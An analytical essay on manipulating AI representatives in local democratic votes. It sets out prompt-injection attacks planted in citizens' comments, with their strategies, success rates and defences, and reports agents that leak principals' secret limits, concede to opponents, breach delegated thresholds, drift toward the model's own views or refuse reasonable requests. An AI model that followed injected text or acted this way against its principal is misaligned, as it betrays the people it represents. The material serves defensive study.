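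A list of approved sites is harder to get around, but attackers can place material on those sites. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized outlets, some of which published them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources.

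The main drawback of an approved list is that it leaves out small and new publishers. For the congestion charge, the best account of how the bus timetable works in practice might be on a residents' blog that no national list includes.

Deciding what goes on the list can also have large effects. Li and colleagues used labels from State Media Monitor, which in 2025 reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. That reclassification changed the label on 58% of American state-media pages in their English data.

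AI companies already make such choices privately. According to EU DisinfoLab's summary, a July 2026 study of 675 news queries to five AI systems in Germany found little transparency about how the systems select sources. The town council has a stake in the vote, and a commercial rating firm has a product to sell. NewsGuard, for example, offers AI companies a service that identifies sites to exclude. A panel with members from both sides of the campaign could publish its list, give reasons and hear appeals, but it would be slow and might exclude a source that embarrasses both sides. The nurse could also choose between several published lists, though she would need to know something about them.

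### Independent confirmation and visible sources

The operator could instead require two independent sources for any fact that affects a vote. This would probably have stopped every attack in Guerra and colleagues' experiment, since each relied on one page. But an attacker can publish on several sites, so the software would have to recognise copies, paraphrases and shared owners. The rule also fails where honest sources are scarce. The council's traffic survey may be the only one in the town, and a representative following the rule would have to ignore it.

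The operator could record provenance, meaning where each statement came from, without excluding any sources. It could save a copy of every page a representative used, with its publisher and publication date, and show the nurse which statements rest on a single source. The software must also check that the page supports the statement. A study cited by NPR found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources.

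Checking a representative's sources takes time, which the principal hoped to save by using one. Few users of the deliberation website Habermolt correct anything their agents write, so most would probably not read a list of sources either. Readers may also miss a warning that appears late in an answer. In NPR's test, Meta's chatbot repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. Source records would be more useful to an auditor, who could search all 1,000 representatives' logs for a page that suddenly became popular before the vote.

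### Waiting before using new material

A delay would help against claims like the one about Talarico, but only if the representative waits 48 hours and then checks the claim against everything published in the meantime, including rebuttals that are only an hour old. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) appeared one day after the video. Hiding every page for 48 hours would not have worked, because representatives would have seen the video on 22 October and the fact check on 23 October.

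This lets anything that looks like a rebuttal through faster, which an attacker could exploit to discredit a true story. The delay also keeps out real news. If the council discovered the day before the vote that it had understated the charge by half, the representatives would vote on the old figure unless someone had the power to make an exception. Waiting also doesn't help if nobody is monitoring the void. Guerra and colleagues' pages had already been online for 25 days when the researchers asked the chatbots about them.

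### Separating facts from the principal's values

The operator could also limit what retrieved text can change. One program would look up specific facts and return only short answers with their sources. A second would apply the nurse's priorities to those answers without reading any web pages.

Suppose she says how much she would pay each month, v, for every percentage point by which the charge reduces pollution near schools. If the reduction is r points and the charge costs her c a month, her representative votes yes when

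v × r > c

With v = $2 and c = $40, the representative votes yes only if pollution falls by more than 20 points. If honest research puts the reduction at 10, a lobby group that wants a yes vote has to get a figure above 20 into the look-up. Emotional stories and recommendations can't affect the vote, and an auditor has only one number to check.

A false number can still get through, so this design also needs one of the other defences. The nurse has to do more at the start, and many values are hard to express as a price. The students who trained their own voting agents at Stanford were often unsure what they thought even about a single proposal. Whoever writes the list of facts to look up also gains influence, because a list that covers pollution but omits shopkeepers' income would favour the charge. Neither Guerra and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested this separation, so its benefit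 in practice is unknown.

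## Instructions hidden in citizens' submissions

A planted web page gives a representative false or one-sided information, while a prompt injection is text that the model should only read but instead follows as an instruction. In the town, a resident's comment on the congestion charge could consist only of a command to the software that processes it.

Operators can protect their servers and prompts by limiting who has access to them, but they can't do this with the comment box because the system depends on citizens writing to it in their own words, as Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*.

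### Why a model acts on text it was only meant to read

A citizen's comment reaches the model in the same prompt as the operator's instructions. The operator can put a label in front of the comment, but the label is also text, so an attacker can imitate it.

Older kinds of software keep commands and data apart. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) points out that AI agents lack this separation, so a document enters the prompt with the same authority as the user's request. Developers train models to ignore instructions embedded in data, which helps but doesn't guarantee that the models will ignore them.

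One planted text can also reach many representatives. On the deliberation website Habermolt, for example, every agent ranks the same candidate statements. If the representatives of all 520 people in the town who oppose the charge read the same planted comment, it would need to sway only 21 of those representatives, or about 4%, for the charge to pass.

### Overwriting one opinion in a Habermas Machine group

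The most detailed test of such attacks in a political setting uses data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. In their 2023 experiment in the UK, groups of about five people wrote opinions on a policy question. The mediator drafted a consensus statement from these opinions and revised it in response to the group's critiques. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

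Gudiño and colleagues used only the opinions from the first stage. They selected 301 questions that people could answer yes, no or not sure, such as whether the UK should introduce a universal basic income. They kept 62 questions for testing and used the other 239 to develop a defence.

A small language model sorted each opinion into "agree", "disagree" or "ambiguous". It matched GPT-4o's labels on 98% of 600 opinions it had not been trained on. The researchers then defined each group's majority position. If c₁ of n people agree and c₀ disagree, the position is

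- agree, if c₁ > n/2, or if c₁ = n/2 and c₀ < n/2
- disagree, if the same holds with c₀ and c₁ swapped
- ambiguous, in all other cases

A group that splits three to two therefore has a clear position, while a group with two supporters, two opponents and one undecided member does not.

The researchers simulated an attack by replacing one person's opinion with a planted text. The texts varied in three ways. Some told the model to drop its task, while others falsely said the task was finished and then set a new one. Some argued for the policy and others against it. They also used five rhetorical strategies: direct commands, claims that agreement was impossible, emotional appeals, invented expert endorsements and invented statistics. A person could have read and understood all of the texts, and the researchers did not test attacks that look like computer code.

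Three small models wrote consensus statements from the original and altered sets of opinions: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano and the Swiss model Apertus 8B. Gudiño and colleagues kept only the 35,521 pairs in which the original statement matched the group's majority position. The attack success rate was the share of pairs in which the two statements took different positions (agree, disagree or ambiguous), even if the change wasn't in the direction the attacker intended.

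### How often one planted text changed the statement

With the Llama model, roughly 26% to 39% of attacks succeeded in most policy areas, and some succeeded in every area. Commands, and claims that agreement was impossible, worked best, succeeding 35% to 52% of the time across the three models. Emotional language and invented statistics succeeded only 25% to 32% of the time. This suggests that the main problem is that the models mistake the material they are given for instructions, rather than that they are easily persuaded by argument.

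The attacks helped some political parties more than others. Gudiño and colleagues had a language model compare the questions with the 2024 manifestos of 15 British and Northern Irish parties to see which parties would benefit from each change. With Llama, success rates ranged from about 41% to nearly 80% for unionist and socially conservative parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, and were generally below 27% for the others. The other two models showed a similar gap.

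The cause of this gap is unclear. The models may more readily follow instructions that push in one political direction. Or most groups may already have held views closer to the other parties' manifestos, leaving attacks in favour of those parties less to change. Each party's rate also covers a different set of questions, because manifestos don't mention every policy.

Larger groups gave only partial protection. The researchers repeated the test with 26,502 comments by candidates for the Swiss parliament, taken from the voting advice site Smartvote, combining 5 to 40 at a time. A single planted text still changed some statements even with more than 30 contributors.

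Gudiño-Rosero, the lead author, extended the British test to seven small models in the October 2026 dissertation. All seven were more vulnerable when the original statement was ambiguous. Attacks in favour of a policy turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of opposing ones into agreement. Attacks against a policy turned 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of supportive ones into opposition. An attacker also has the most to gain when a group is evenly divided.

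The models made many mistakes without any attack. Llama's statements failed to match the majority position 62.3% of the time, compared with 56.6% for GPT-4.1 Nano, 60.5% for Apertus and 32.3% for the original Habermas Machine. Gudiño and colleagues excluded these failures so that they wouldn't count as successful attacks. However, a model that is wrong this often may have been right by luck in some of the remaining cases, and in those cases even a harmless change to the prompt could have changed the answer.

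The measured rates therefore probably include some ordinary instability. Replacing an opinion with a harmless text on the same side would show how much. But instability can't easily explain why commands worked better than invented statistics, because it should affect all the strategies about equally.

### A defence in three steps

The first step is to detect the hidden instructions. Gudiño and colleagues used GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an open model from OpenAI that labels text according to a written policy. Their policy required each opinion to address only the question and not mention the AI or try to influence it. The detector flagged 99.3% of 10,926 attack texts and none of 753 real opinions. The software replaced each flagged text with a note that the opinion had been deleted.

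Finding no false alarms in 753 opinions is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, or four of the town's 1,000 citizens. The policy would also be awkward in a consultation about the council's use of AI, where residents have to mention AI to answer the question. An opponent could also circulate a template letter containing a hidden instruction, so that the software deletes the comments of honest people who copy it. Telling people when their comments are deleted and letting them resubmit would reduce this risk.

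In the second step, the small classifier assigns each remaining opinion a stance, and a language model reduces its reasons to a short bulleted list. This removes most of the original wording, including any command that got past the detector. It also loses nuance, and the language model can invent a reason or follow an injected command itself.

The third step is reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many answers and software rewards the better ones. For each set of opinions, Llama wrote six candidate answers. It had to list each participant's stance, count them and then write a statement. In simplified notation, the reward was

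R = F + M + 2[cos(g, o) − cos(g, b)]

F is 1 if the answer has the required format, and M is 1 if the statement matches the majority position. The last part compares the meaning of texts using cosine similarity, which Low and colleagues applied to opinions on Habermolt. In this part, g is the generated statement, o is the statement written without an attack, and b is the average of 3,000 ordinary statements. Subtracting the similarity to b stops the model from earning a high reward with a vague statement that would fit any question.

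### Why the near-zero result is too optimistic

In the 2025 paper, the full defence reduced Llama's attack success rate to between 0% and 1.9%, but this rate counted only changes between agree and disagree. It excluded attacks that turned a clear majority into a statement that the group was divided. Gudiño and colleagues left out ambiguous outcomes because small changes can alter them. But an attacker who wants to block a policy may be satisfied with an ambiguous statement, and one of the two most effective strategies was to claim that no agreement was possible.

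Gudiño-Rosero's dissertation includes the ambiguous outcomes. It calls the result the misalignment rate, and the figures below are for the same Llama model.

| Defence | Misalignment rate under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detection | 47.7% |
| Detection, then stances and reasons | 41.6% |
| All three steps | 20.2% |
| Calculator tool in place of reinforcement learning | 29.6% |
| Other training methods against injection | 46–47% |

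Detection caught more than 99% of the attacks but lowered the rate by only about 10 percentage points. Planted instructions can't explain most of the remaining 47.7%, because the software had already deleted them. More likely, Llama is bad at working out what the majority thinks, which fits its high error rate without attacks. If so, the large improvement from the third step comes mainly from better counting.

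For a yes/no vote such as the town's, ordinary software can count the stances without a language model. A consensus statement is harder, because the language model writing it can still misstate a correct count.

Even with all three steps, 27% to 29% of statements that originally opposed a policy became ambiguous under attack. The defence also changed about 15% of statements when nobody attacked, compared with 1.2% to 3.7% in the 2025 paper. If each of these changes is an error, the defence is worth using only when attacks are fairly common. Let f be the share of deliberations that someone attacks. The defence reduces the total number of errors if

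0.202f + 0.15(1 − f) < 0.579f

which is true when f is above about 28%. This is a rough estimate, and it may be unfair to the defence, since some of the changes could be corrections of Llama's ordinary mistakes.

The defence also has a majority rule built into it. Training rewards the model for siding with three people against two, but a consensus statement is supposed to express what all five can accept. A group that wanted a compromise, or required a two-thirds majority, would have to train the model differently. Gudiño-Rosero says future research should test other rules.

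All of these results come from tests using known attacks, and an attacker who can study a published defence will look for texts that get past it.

### Limiting what a comment can do

A different approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023, in which a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't take actions, and a privileged model chooses the actions without ever seeing the text. If the quarantined model writes a summary, ordinary software can insert it into an email or a web page without showing it to the privileged model. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, also keeps untrusted text from influencing which actions the agent takes.

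This works when the agent can decide what to do without knowing what the text contains. A representative often can't, because it is supposed to take other people's views into account. A related problem is that designs that fix the whole plan in advance are less suitable for long tasks where an agent has to revise its strategy as it learns more (*Twin Agent*, 2026). A deliberation with several rounds is one of these tasks.

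*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the quarantined model may pass information to the privileged one, but only as whole numbers, decimals, yes/no values or choices from a fixed list. None of these can contain a new instruction.

They tested the idea on agents that shop online, schedule meetings and fix software bugs. The shopping agent is the closest to a representative, because it has to consider reviews that anyone can write. For each review, the quarantined model returned two numbers, which rated how strongly the review supported the product and how relevant it was. The privileged model received the median of each and the number of reviews. In all three tests, the attack success rate fell to zero. The shopping and scheduling agents remained as useful as before.

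In the town, a quarantined model could read each comment and return "supports", "opposes" or "unclear", and a topic from a list. It should process each comment separately. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a design that starts each untrusted agent with an empty context, so that it sees only the data the software passes to it. A planted instruction could then change only the position and topic recorded for the comment that contains it. The attacker would gain little, since anyone can already misstate their own opinion.

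The labels can still be wrong, and the median protects against manipulation only if most comments are honest. Gudiño and colleagues based their second step on this research, but their bullet points are free text, which Jacob and colleagues' rule would block.

The main drawback is that the representative no longer receives any arguments. If a resident points out that the boundary of the charging zone runs between the hospital and its car park, the privileged model would receive only a record that one more person opposes the charge, on the topic of traffic. A list written in advance can't include a problem that nobody has thought of yet, and finding such problems is one of the main reasons to hold a consultation.

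An operator could use different designs for different jobs. The program that casts votes would receive only numbers and fixed labels. Another program could read full comments and draft a consensus statement, but it could not vote or edit anyone's profile, and people would check its draft. Current agents often don't limit permissions this way. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security* notes that an add-on that needs to read only one file can gain access to every file the agent can reach. Habermolt's agents can edit their users' profiles, so an injection that changed a profile could affect every later deliberation.

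### What developers report about newer models

The models in the Habermas Machine tests are small, and the leading developers' newest models are much harder to attack this way. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios where the model used a web browser. The system card also reports a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

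How often attacks succeed can vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. So some situations must be much harder to exploit than others, and an average is a poor guide to any particular one.

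None of these tests measured whether a citizen's comment can change a vote. If the Gray Swan rates applied to the town, an attacker who submitted 15 comments would switch about 29 of the 520 opponents' votes if the representatives ran on Opus 4.8, enough to pass the charge, and about 10 if they ran on Opus 5, which would not be enough. But these estimates assume that the representatives fail independently. They use the same model and nearly the same prompt, so a comment that works on one may well work on hundreds.

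A town might also choose a weaker model because small models are cheap and can run on the council's own computers, which keeps citizens' political profiles away from a foreign company. Gudiño-Rosero recommends that citizens keep control of the models that represent them and cites Apertus as a step in that direction. Apertus was also one of the models that a single planted opinion could redirect. An operator that chooses such a model for privacy has more reason to keep raw comments away from the program that votes.

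## Bargaining tactics and persuasion between representatives

Other participants can sway a representative without hiding an instruction or breaking any technical rule. It may yield because developers train models to be agreeable, or drift towards the base model's opinions during a long discussion. Other participants may also gain an advantage through procedure, for example by speaking last or ranking options tactically.

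### Yielding to the other side

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes AI agents' tendency to give in to each other largely to this training. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, similarly argue that an agent negotiating for someone treats its opponent as the user it should please. In their example, the owner of a used car tells her agent to ask for $15,000, accept no less than $12,000 and keep that minimum secret. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent names it. The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500, and the agent accepts.

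Li and Shi tested 13 models in such situations. Nine failed their principals in at most about 20% of trials. Three failed in more than half, but mostly by refusing reasonable requests. Li and Shi tried two remedies, a prompt with seven loyalty rules and additional training, but with both, fewer leaks meant more refusals. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites other studies in which people exploited models through persistence, and in which models conceded where a human would have held out.

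Agents also become more agreeable as they talk. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the average agreement score rose from 0.279 in the first three turns to 0.688 by turns 18 to 20, while rebuttal fell from 0.157 to 0.061. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated deliberations on rules for groups of AI agents, and every one ended at the earliest permitted round because the representatives already agreed. This may be partly because the researchers prompted representatives to adjust their positions when someone gave a good reason.

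A majority adds pressure to agree. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tested agents on questions with known answers. When most agents started out wrong, debate ended with all of them agreeing on the wrong answer 76% of the time for both models reported, compared with 54% and 43% when the agents did not communicate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a prompt that rewarded correctness over agreement did not reduce how often agents switched from right answers to wrong ones. Political questions rarely have a known answer, but a representative whose principal is in the minority still has to keep arguing her case.

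### Drift towards the model's own opinions

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) staged debates between a Republican agent, a Democratic agent and a "default" agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". The agents discussed gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and rated their own attitudes from 0 to 10 after each round. The default agent's ratings barely changed, and the other two agents' ratings moved towards them. The default agent leaned Democratic on three of the four topics, so the Republican agents changed most.

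The same drift occurred without the default agent in the debate, and even when two Republican agents talked to each other, although like-minded people usually become more extreme in such discussions. Taubenfeld and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model on 2,000 answers it had written while playing a Republican. This took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. The debaters kept their original background stories, but their attitudes shifted towards the Republican side.

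*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) tested newer models. Groups of ten agents, five strongly for and five strongly against electric car subsidies, talked for 20 rounds. After every round, a six-item questionnaire scored each agent's position from −1 to 1. A control group answered the questionnaire without discussion.

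| Model | Average movement with discussion | Without discussion | Still on assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.17 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 60% |

Every agent stayed on its side when there was no discussion. The oldest model held its position as well as any other, so newer models do not necessarily drift less. The samples were small, with 30 agents for most models, and a different prompt might change the models' ranking.

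Some of this movement is probably conformity to the group rather than a pull towards the model's own view. In a related test with less committed personas, a formula that averages an agent's starting position with its peers' opinions fitted Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol best. But the spread of opinions among the Claude Opus 5 agents in that test also fell from 0.47 to 0.14 when they answered the questionnaire repeatedly without any discussion. A representative with a vague profile may therefore drift even if nobody tries to persuade it.

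A model may also refuse to argue its principal's case from the start. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), agents that were supposed to defend a false claim about the MMR vaccine argued against it in 97% of their messages. That limits misinformation, but a citizen who holds such a belief would have a representative that argues against it.

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a model from physics to explain how a slight shared leaning can take over a group. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 (all against) to 1 (all for). After each round it becomes

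m′ = tanh[(Jm + h) / T]

where J is how strongly agents follow one another, h is their shared leaning and T is the randomness of their answers. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Start with an evenly split group, a slight leaning of h = 0.05 and T = 1. If J is 0.5, the group settles at about 55% in favour. If J is 1.5, it settles at about 94%. The change comes when J/T passes 1, although it is more gradual in small groups. In Okawa's experiments with stock picking and with judging AI answers, groups reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds when randomness was low. Mixing different kinds of agents reduced the effect.

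### Writing more, cooperating less and speaking last

Anthis and colleagues measured which tactics work in a simulated budget negotiation. They used 368 AI-generated personas and six topics, such as AI and privacy, each with four spending priorities. A representative interviewed each persona and then joined a discussion with four other representatives. In each round, every representative sent one message, and then another model, the Policy Writer, drafted a budget. The researchers started 6,000 deliberations and dropped 53 in which a model refused to discuss biological research, leaving 5,947.

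They randomised six factors:

- message length, from about 5 to 100 words
- cooperativeness, from 1 to 10
- analytical style, from 1 (simple emotional appeals) to 10 (step-by-step arguments)
- whether the representative gave no numbers, stated its persona's preferred percentages or asked for more than the persona wanted
- speaking order
- the underlying model: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or Mistral Large

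They measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one the persona wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|)

Here p is the persona's percentage for each priority and g is the group's. Suppose a persona wants to split the privacy budget 50, 30, 10 and 10, and the group chooses 30, 30, 20 and 20. The differences are 20, 0, 10 and 10, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80, meaning that 20% of the money went somewhere the persona did not want it.

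Every factor except analytical style had a statistically significant effect. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than each of the other models, and Mistral Large had less. The effect sizes below come from a repeat of 6,000 deliberations in which all representatives ran on Google's Gemini models.

| Change | Effect on similarity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | +0.36 |
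| One point less cooperative | +0.34 |
| Stating the preferred percentages, compared with no numbers | +2.45 |
| Asking for more than the preferred percentages, compared with no numbers | +2.12 |
| Speaking one place later | +0.44 |
| One point more analytical | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Most influential Gemini model, compared with the least | +1.28 |

These effects look small, but taking part at all made a difference of only 6.22 points. A persona's similarity to its own group's budget averaged 74.99, compared with 68.77 for the budgets of groups it had not joined. If the effects are additive, a blunt representative that writes 100 words, states numbers and speaks last would finish about 10.7 points ahead of a very cooperative one that writes five words, gives no numbers and speaks first.

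Some of this influence may have worked on the Policy Writer rather than on the other representatives. A model that drafts a budget from a transcript could easily give more weight to long messages, clear numbers and whatever it read last. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Its principals were also simulated, and real ones might give less extreme instructions. But anyone can give these instructions, so a campaign could publish a template for its supporters to paste into their agents.

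### Why honest rankings don't always pay

A voting rule would ignore the length of a message, but it creates other opportunities for manipulation. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that allow at least three options to win, let voters rank the options in any order, and always pick one winner without using chance. Under any such rule, either one voter's ranking always decides the result, or a voter can sometimes get an outcome she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

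Suppose 100 citizens choose between an all-day congestion charge, a peak-hours charge and no charge, using the Schulze method.

| Citizens | Honest ranking | Tactical ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | All-day, peak, none | All-day, none, peak |
| 35 | Peak, all-day, none | Peak, none, all-day |
| 20 | None, peak, all-day | The same |

If everyone is honest, the peak-hours charge wins, beating the all-day charge 55 to 45 and the no-charge option 80 to 20. If the 45 supporters of the all-day charge submit their tactical ranking instead, the no-charge option beats the peak-hours charge 65 to 35, which creates a cycle. The weakest win in the cycle is the peak-hours charge's 55 to 45 win over the all-day charge, so the all-day charge wins. The tactic would still work if only 36 of the 45 used it.

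If the 35 supporters of the peak-hours charge respond by ranking tactically too, the option of no charge beats both alternatives and wins, even though 80 of the 100 citizens like it least.

People rarely vote this way, because they would have to know how others will vote and coordinate with their allies. Software makes both easier. The deliberation website Habermolt displays the distribution of rankings and lets agents revise theirs at any time. A company that ran representatives for millions of people could test huge numbers of false rankings and submit whichever combination helped a chosen group. The theorem does not establish how often such an opportunity arises. One ballot seldom changes the result of a large election, but a company that coordinates many ballots has a much better chance of doing so than any single voter.

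The theorem does not apply in some cases. With only two options and majority rule, honesty is always a voter's best choice, so the town's yes/no vote is safe from false rankings. Drawing one ballot at random also removes the incentive to lie, but it could hand the decision to someone with very unusual views. A third approach works when the options form a natural order, such as none, peak and all-day, and everyone prefers options closer to their favourite. The operator can then ask each citizen only for their favourite and choose the middle one, which in the example is the peak-hours charge. Nobody can gain by lying under this method, but free-text consensus statements seldom form such an order.

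Exaggeration didn't help in the budget experiment, though it would under some simple rules, such as averaging the requests. If four of five representatives ask for 35% for a priority and the fifth wants 60%, the average is 40% if the fifth asks honestly and 48% if it asks for 100%. In the experiment with mixed models, representatives that gave honest numbers gained more influence than those that exaggerated, and with Gemini models there was no significant difference. However, the exaggerating representatives followed a fixed instruction and did not search for the request that would work best.

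### Letting representatives both write and rank

Habermolt's agents both write and rank candidate statements, so an agent might write a statement to win rather than to express its user's view. Low and colleagues expected this to be a weakness. They compared Habermolt with nine alternative methods on ten deliberations. Two AI judges estimated how often agents would prefer each method's statement to a baseline statement that one model wrote directly from all the opinions. The judges also scored each statement from 1 to 5 on how easily a policymaker could act on it. The table shows five of the ten methods, with GPT-5.4 mini's score first and Claude Haiku 4.5's second.

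| Method | Preferred to the baseline | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt: agents write and rank, Schulze count | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| The same rankings with a different count | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model writes, with an instruction to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model writes 15 varied candidates, agents rank them | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| Agents write from their own user's view, then rank | 20% / 37% | 1.8 / 1.5 |

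Habermolt's method produced the most representative statements, and separating writing from ranking did not help. But its statements had developed over weeks, while the alternative methods were much quicker, which may explain some of the difference. The judges also disagreed sharply about specific statements, and no human participants rated the results. Above all, none of the agents had been instructed to manipulate the ranking, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the system would resist agents that had.

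### Procedural remedies

A speaking budget would limit how much each representative can say. Anthis and colleagues suggest, for example, letting each one speak up to ten times at moments of its choice, but they haven't tested this. Since late speakers have more influence, representatives might save their turns for the end. A word limit is simpler. At 0.36 points per ten words, lowering the maximum from 100 words to 30 would reduce the most a representative could gain by speaking longer from 3.4 points to 0.9. But representatives would also find it harder to explain a complicated local problem. Neither limit works if one person can register many representatives.

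Random speaking order is fair on average, but someone still speaks last in each deliberation. In the Gemini experiment, the fifth speaker finished 1.75 points ahead of the first. Changing the order every round would spread the advantage among the speakers, and having everyone submit messages at the same time would remove it.

Giving everyone the same model would stop richer citizens from buying a more persuasive one, but it would also give all the representatives the same leaning. Okawa's results suggest that varied agents resist a biased consensus better. The operator could instead assign each citizen a model at random from a small approved set. Nobody could then pay for a better model, though some citizens would still get a weaker one.

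Having each representative privately record its position before reading anyone else's would help against both yielding and drift. The operator would then ask the principal about any later change. For a yes/no vote, the operator could count the private positions and use the discussion only to find new facts and draft proposals. The drawback is that a representative couldn't act on a good argument without asking its principal.

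The principal could also limit how far her representative may concede. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested agents with two thresholds in consumer negotiations. In the town, the nurse might similarly let her representative accept a charge of up to $20 a month, require it to ask her about anything between $20 and $40, and forbid it to accept more.

The 17 open-weight models that Liu tested often failed to respect such limits. They reached the right outcome without breaching a duty in 6% to 75% of cases, compared with 92% for a simple program with hand-written rules. Across all the models, 48% of agreements breached at least one duty. Liu tried extra instructions and a software guard on one model, but neither improved the overall result much. Liu ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, and stronger commercial models might do better.

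A representative can lose as much by revealing its limit as by exceeding it. When Liu's rule-based program added one sentence stating its limit, its average gain fell from 70% of the best available gain to zero, because the scripted opponent offered exactly that amount. The operator could keep the $40 figure out of the negotiating model's prompt and have ordinary software check each proposed deal against that figure.

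In Liu's test, the simulated principal always answered immediately. A nurse on a night shift might not, so the operator needs a rule for unanswered questions. If silence counted as an abstention, an opponent could win by raising enough difficult questions. The town's charge would pass if 41 no votes became abstentions. It would be safer for the representative to keep to the nurse's last confirmed position.

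## Fake, bought and coerced participants

Suppose every representative in the town does exactly what its principal wants, so the congestion charge would fail by 480 votes to 520. One supporter then registers 41 people who don't exist and gives each a representative. The charge passes by 521 to 520, and an auditor who compared all 1,041 representatives with their profiles would find that every one matched.

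In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants. John Douceur of Microsoft Research analysed the attack in 2002 and showed that a network with no trusted authority to check identities can't rule it out under realistic conditions. Language models make the attack easier, because the same software can write a fake citizen's comments and answer a representative's interview questions. Puzzles that distinguish humans from bots are little help, because the council expects software to take part and needs to know whether a different real person stands behind each representative.

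### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position |
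|---|---|---|
| Firms working for Broadband for America, an industry group | More than 8.5 million | For repeal |
| One 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unknown | More than 1.6 million | Against repeal |

Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 49 cents per fake comment. At that price, 41 invented supporters would cost about $20. The group had hired firms to recruit real people with rewards such as gift cards, but according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the firms made up responses and attached consumers' names without their consent. One firm used details from a data breach. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million.

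Checking the names against a list of residents would not have exposed these fakes, because the names were real. If 600 of a town's 1,000 citizens had signed up for a representative, an impostor could claim any of the other 400 names.

*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, argues that the alarm over fake comments is overwrought and misunderstands this kind of consultation. An agency has to consider the arguments it receives, but it doesn't have to side with the majority. The FCC repealed the rules even though more of the fake comments opposed repeal than supported it. The town's vote lacks this protection because the count decides the outcome.

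The number of messages may also matter more to a small public body that rarely hears from anyone. In June 2025 the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles region rejected fees on gas heaters by 7 votes to 5, after receiving more than 20,000 messages sent through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the authority's staff asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written the messages. Of the five who replied, three knew nothing about them.

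Three out of five is too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were unauthorised. It also isn't clear how the campaign used AI. Nor is it clear whether the messages decided the vote, because a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban in court and many people opposed the fees in person. Ohio officials have a similar problem with comments in the names of people who never authorised them or don't exist, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

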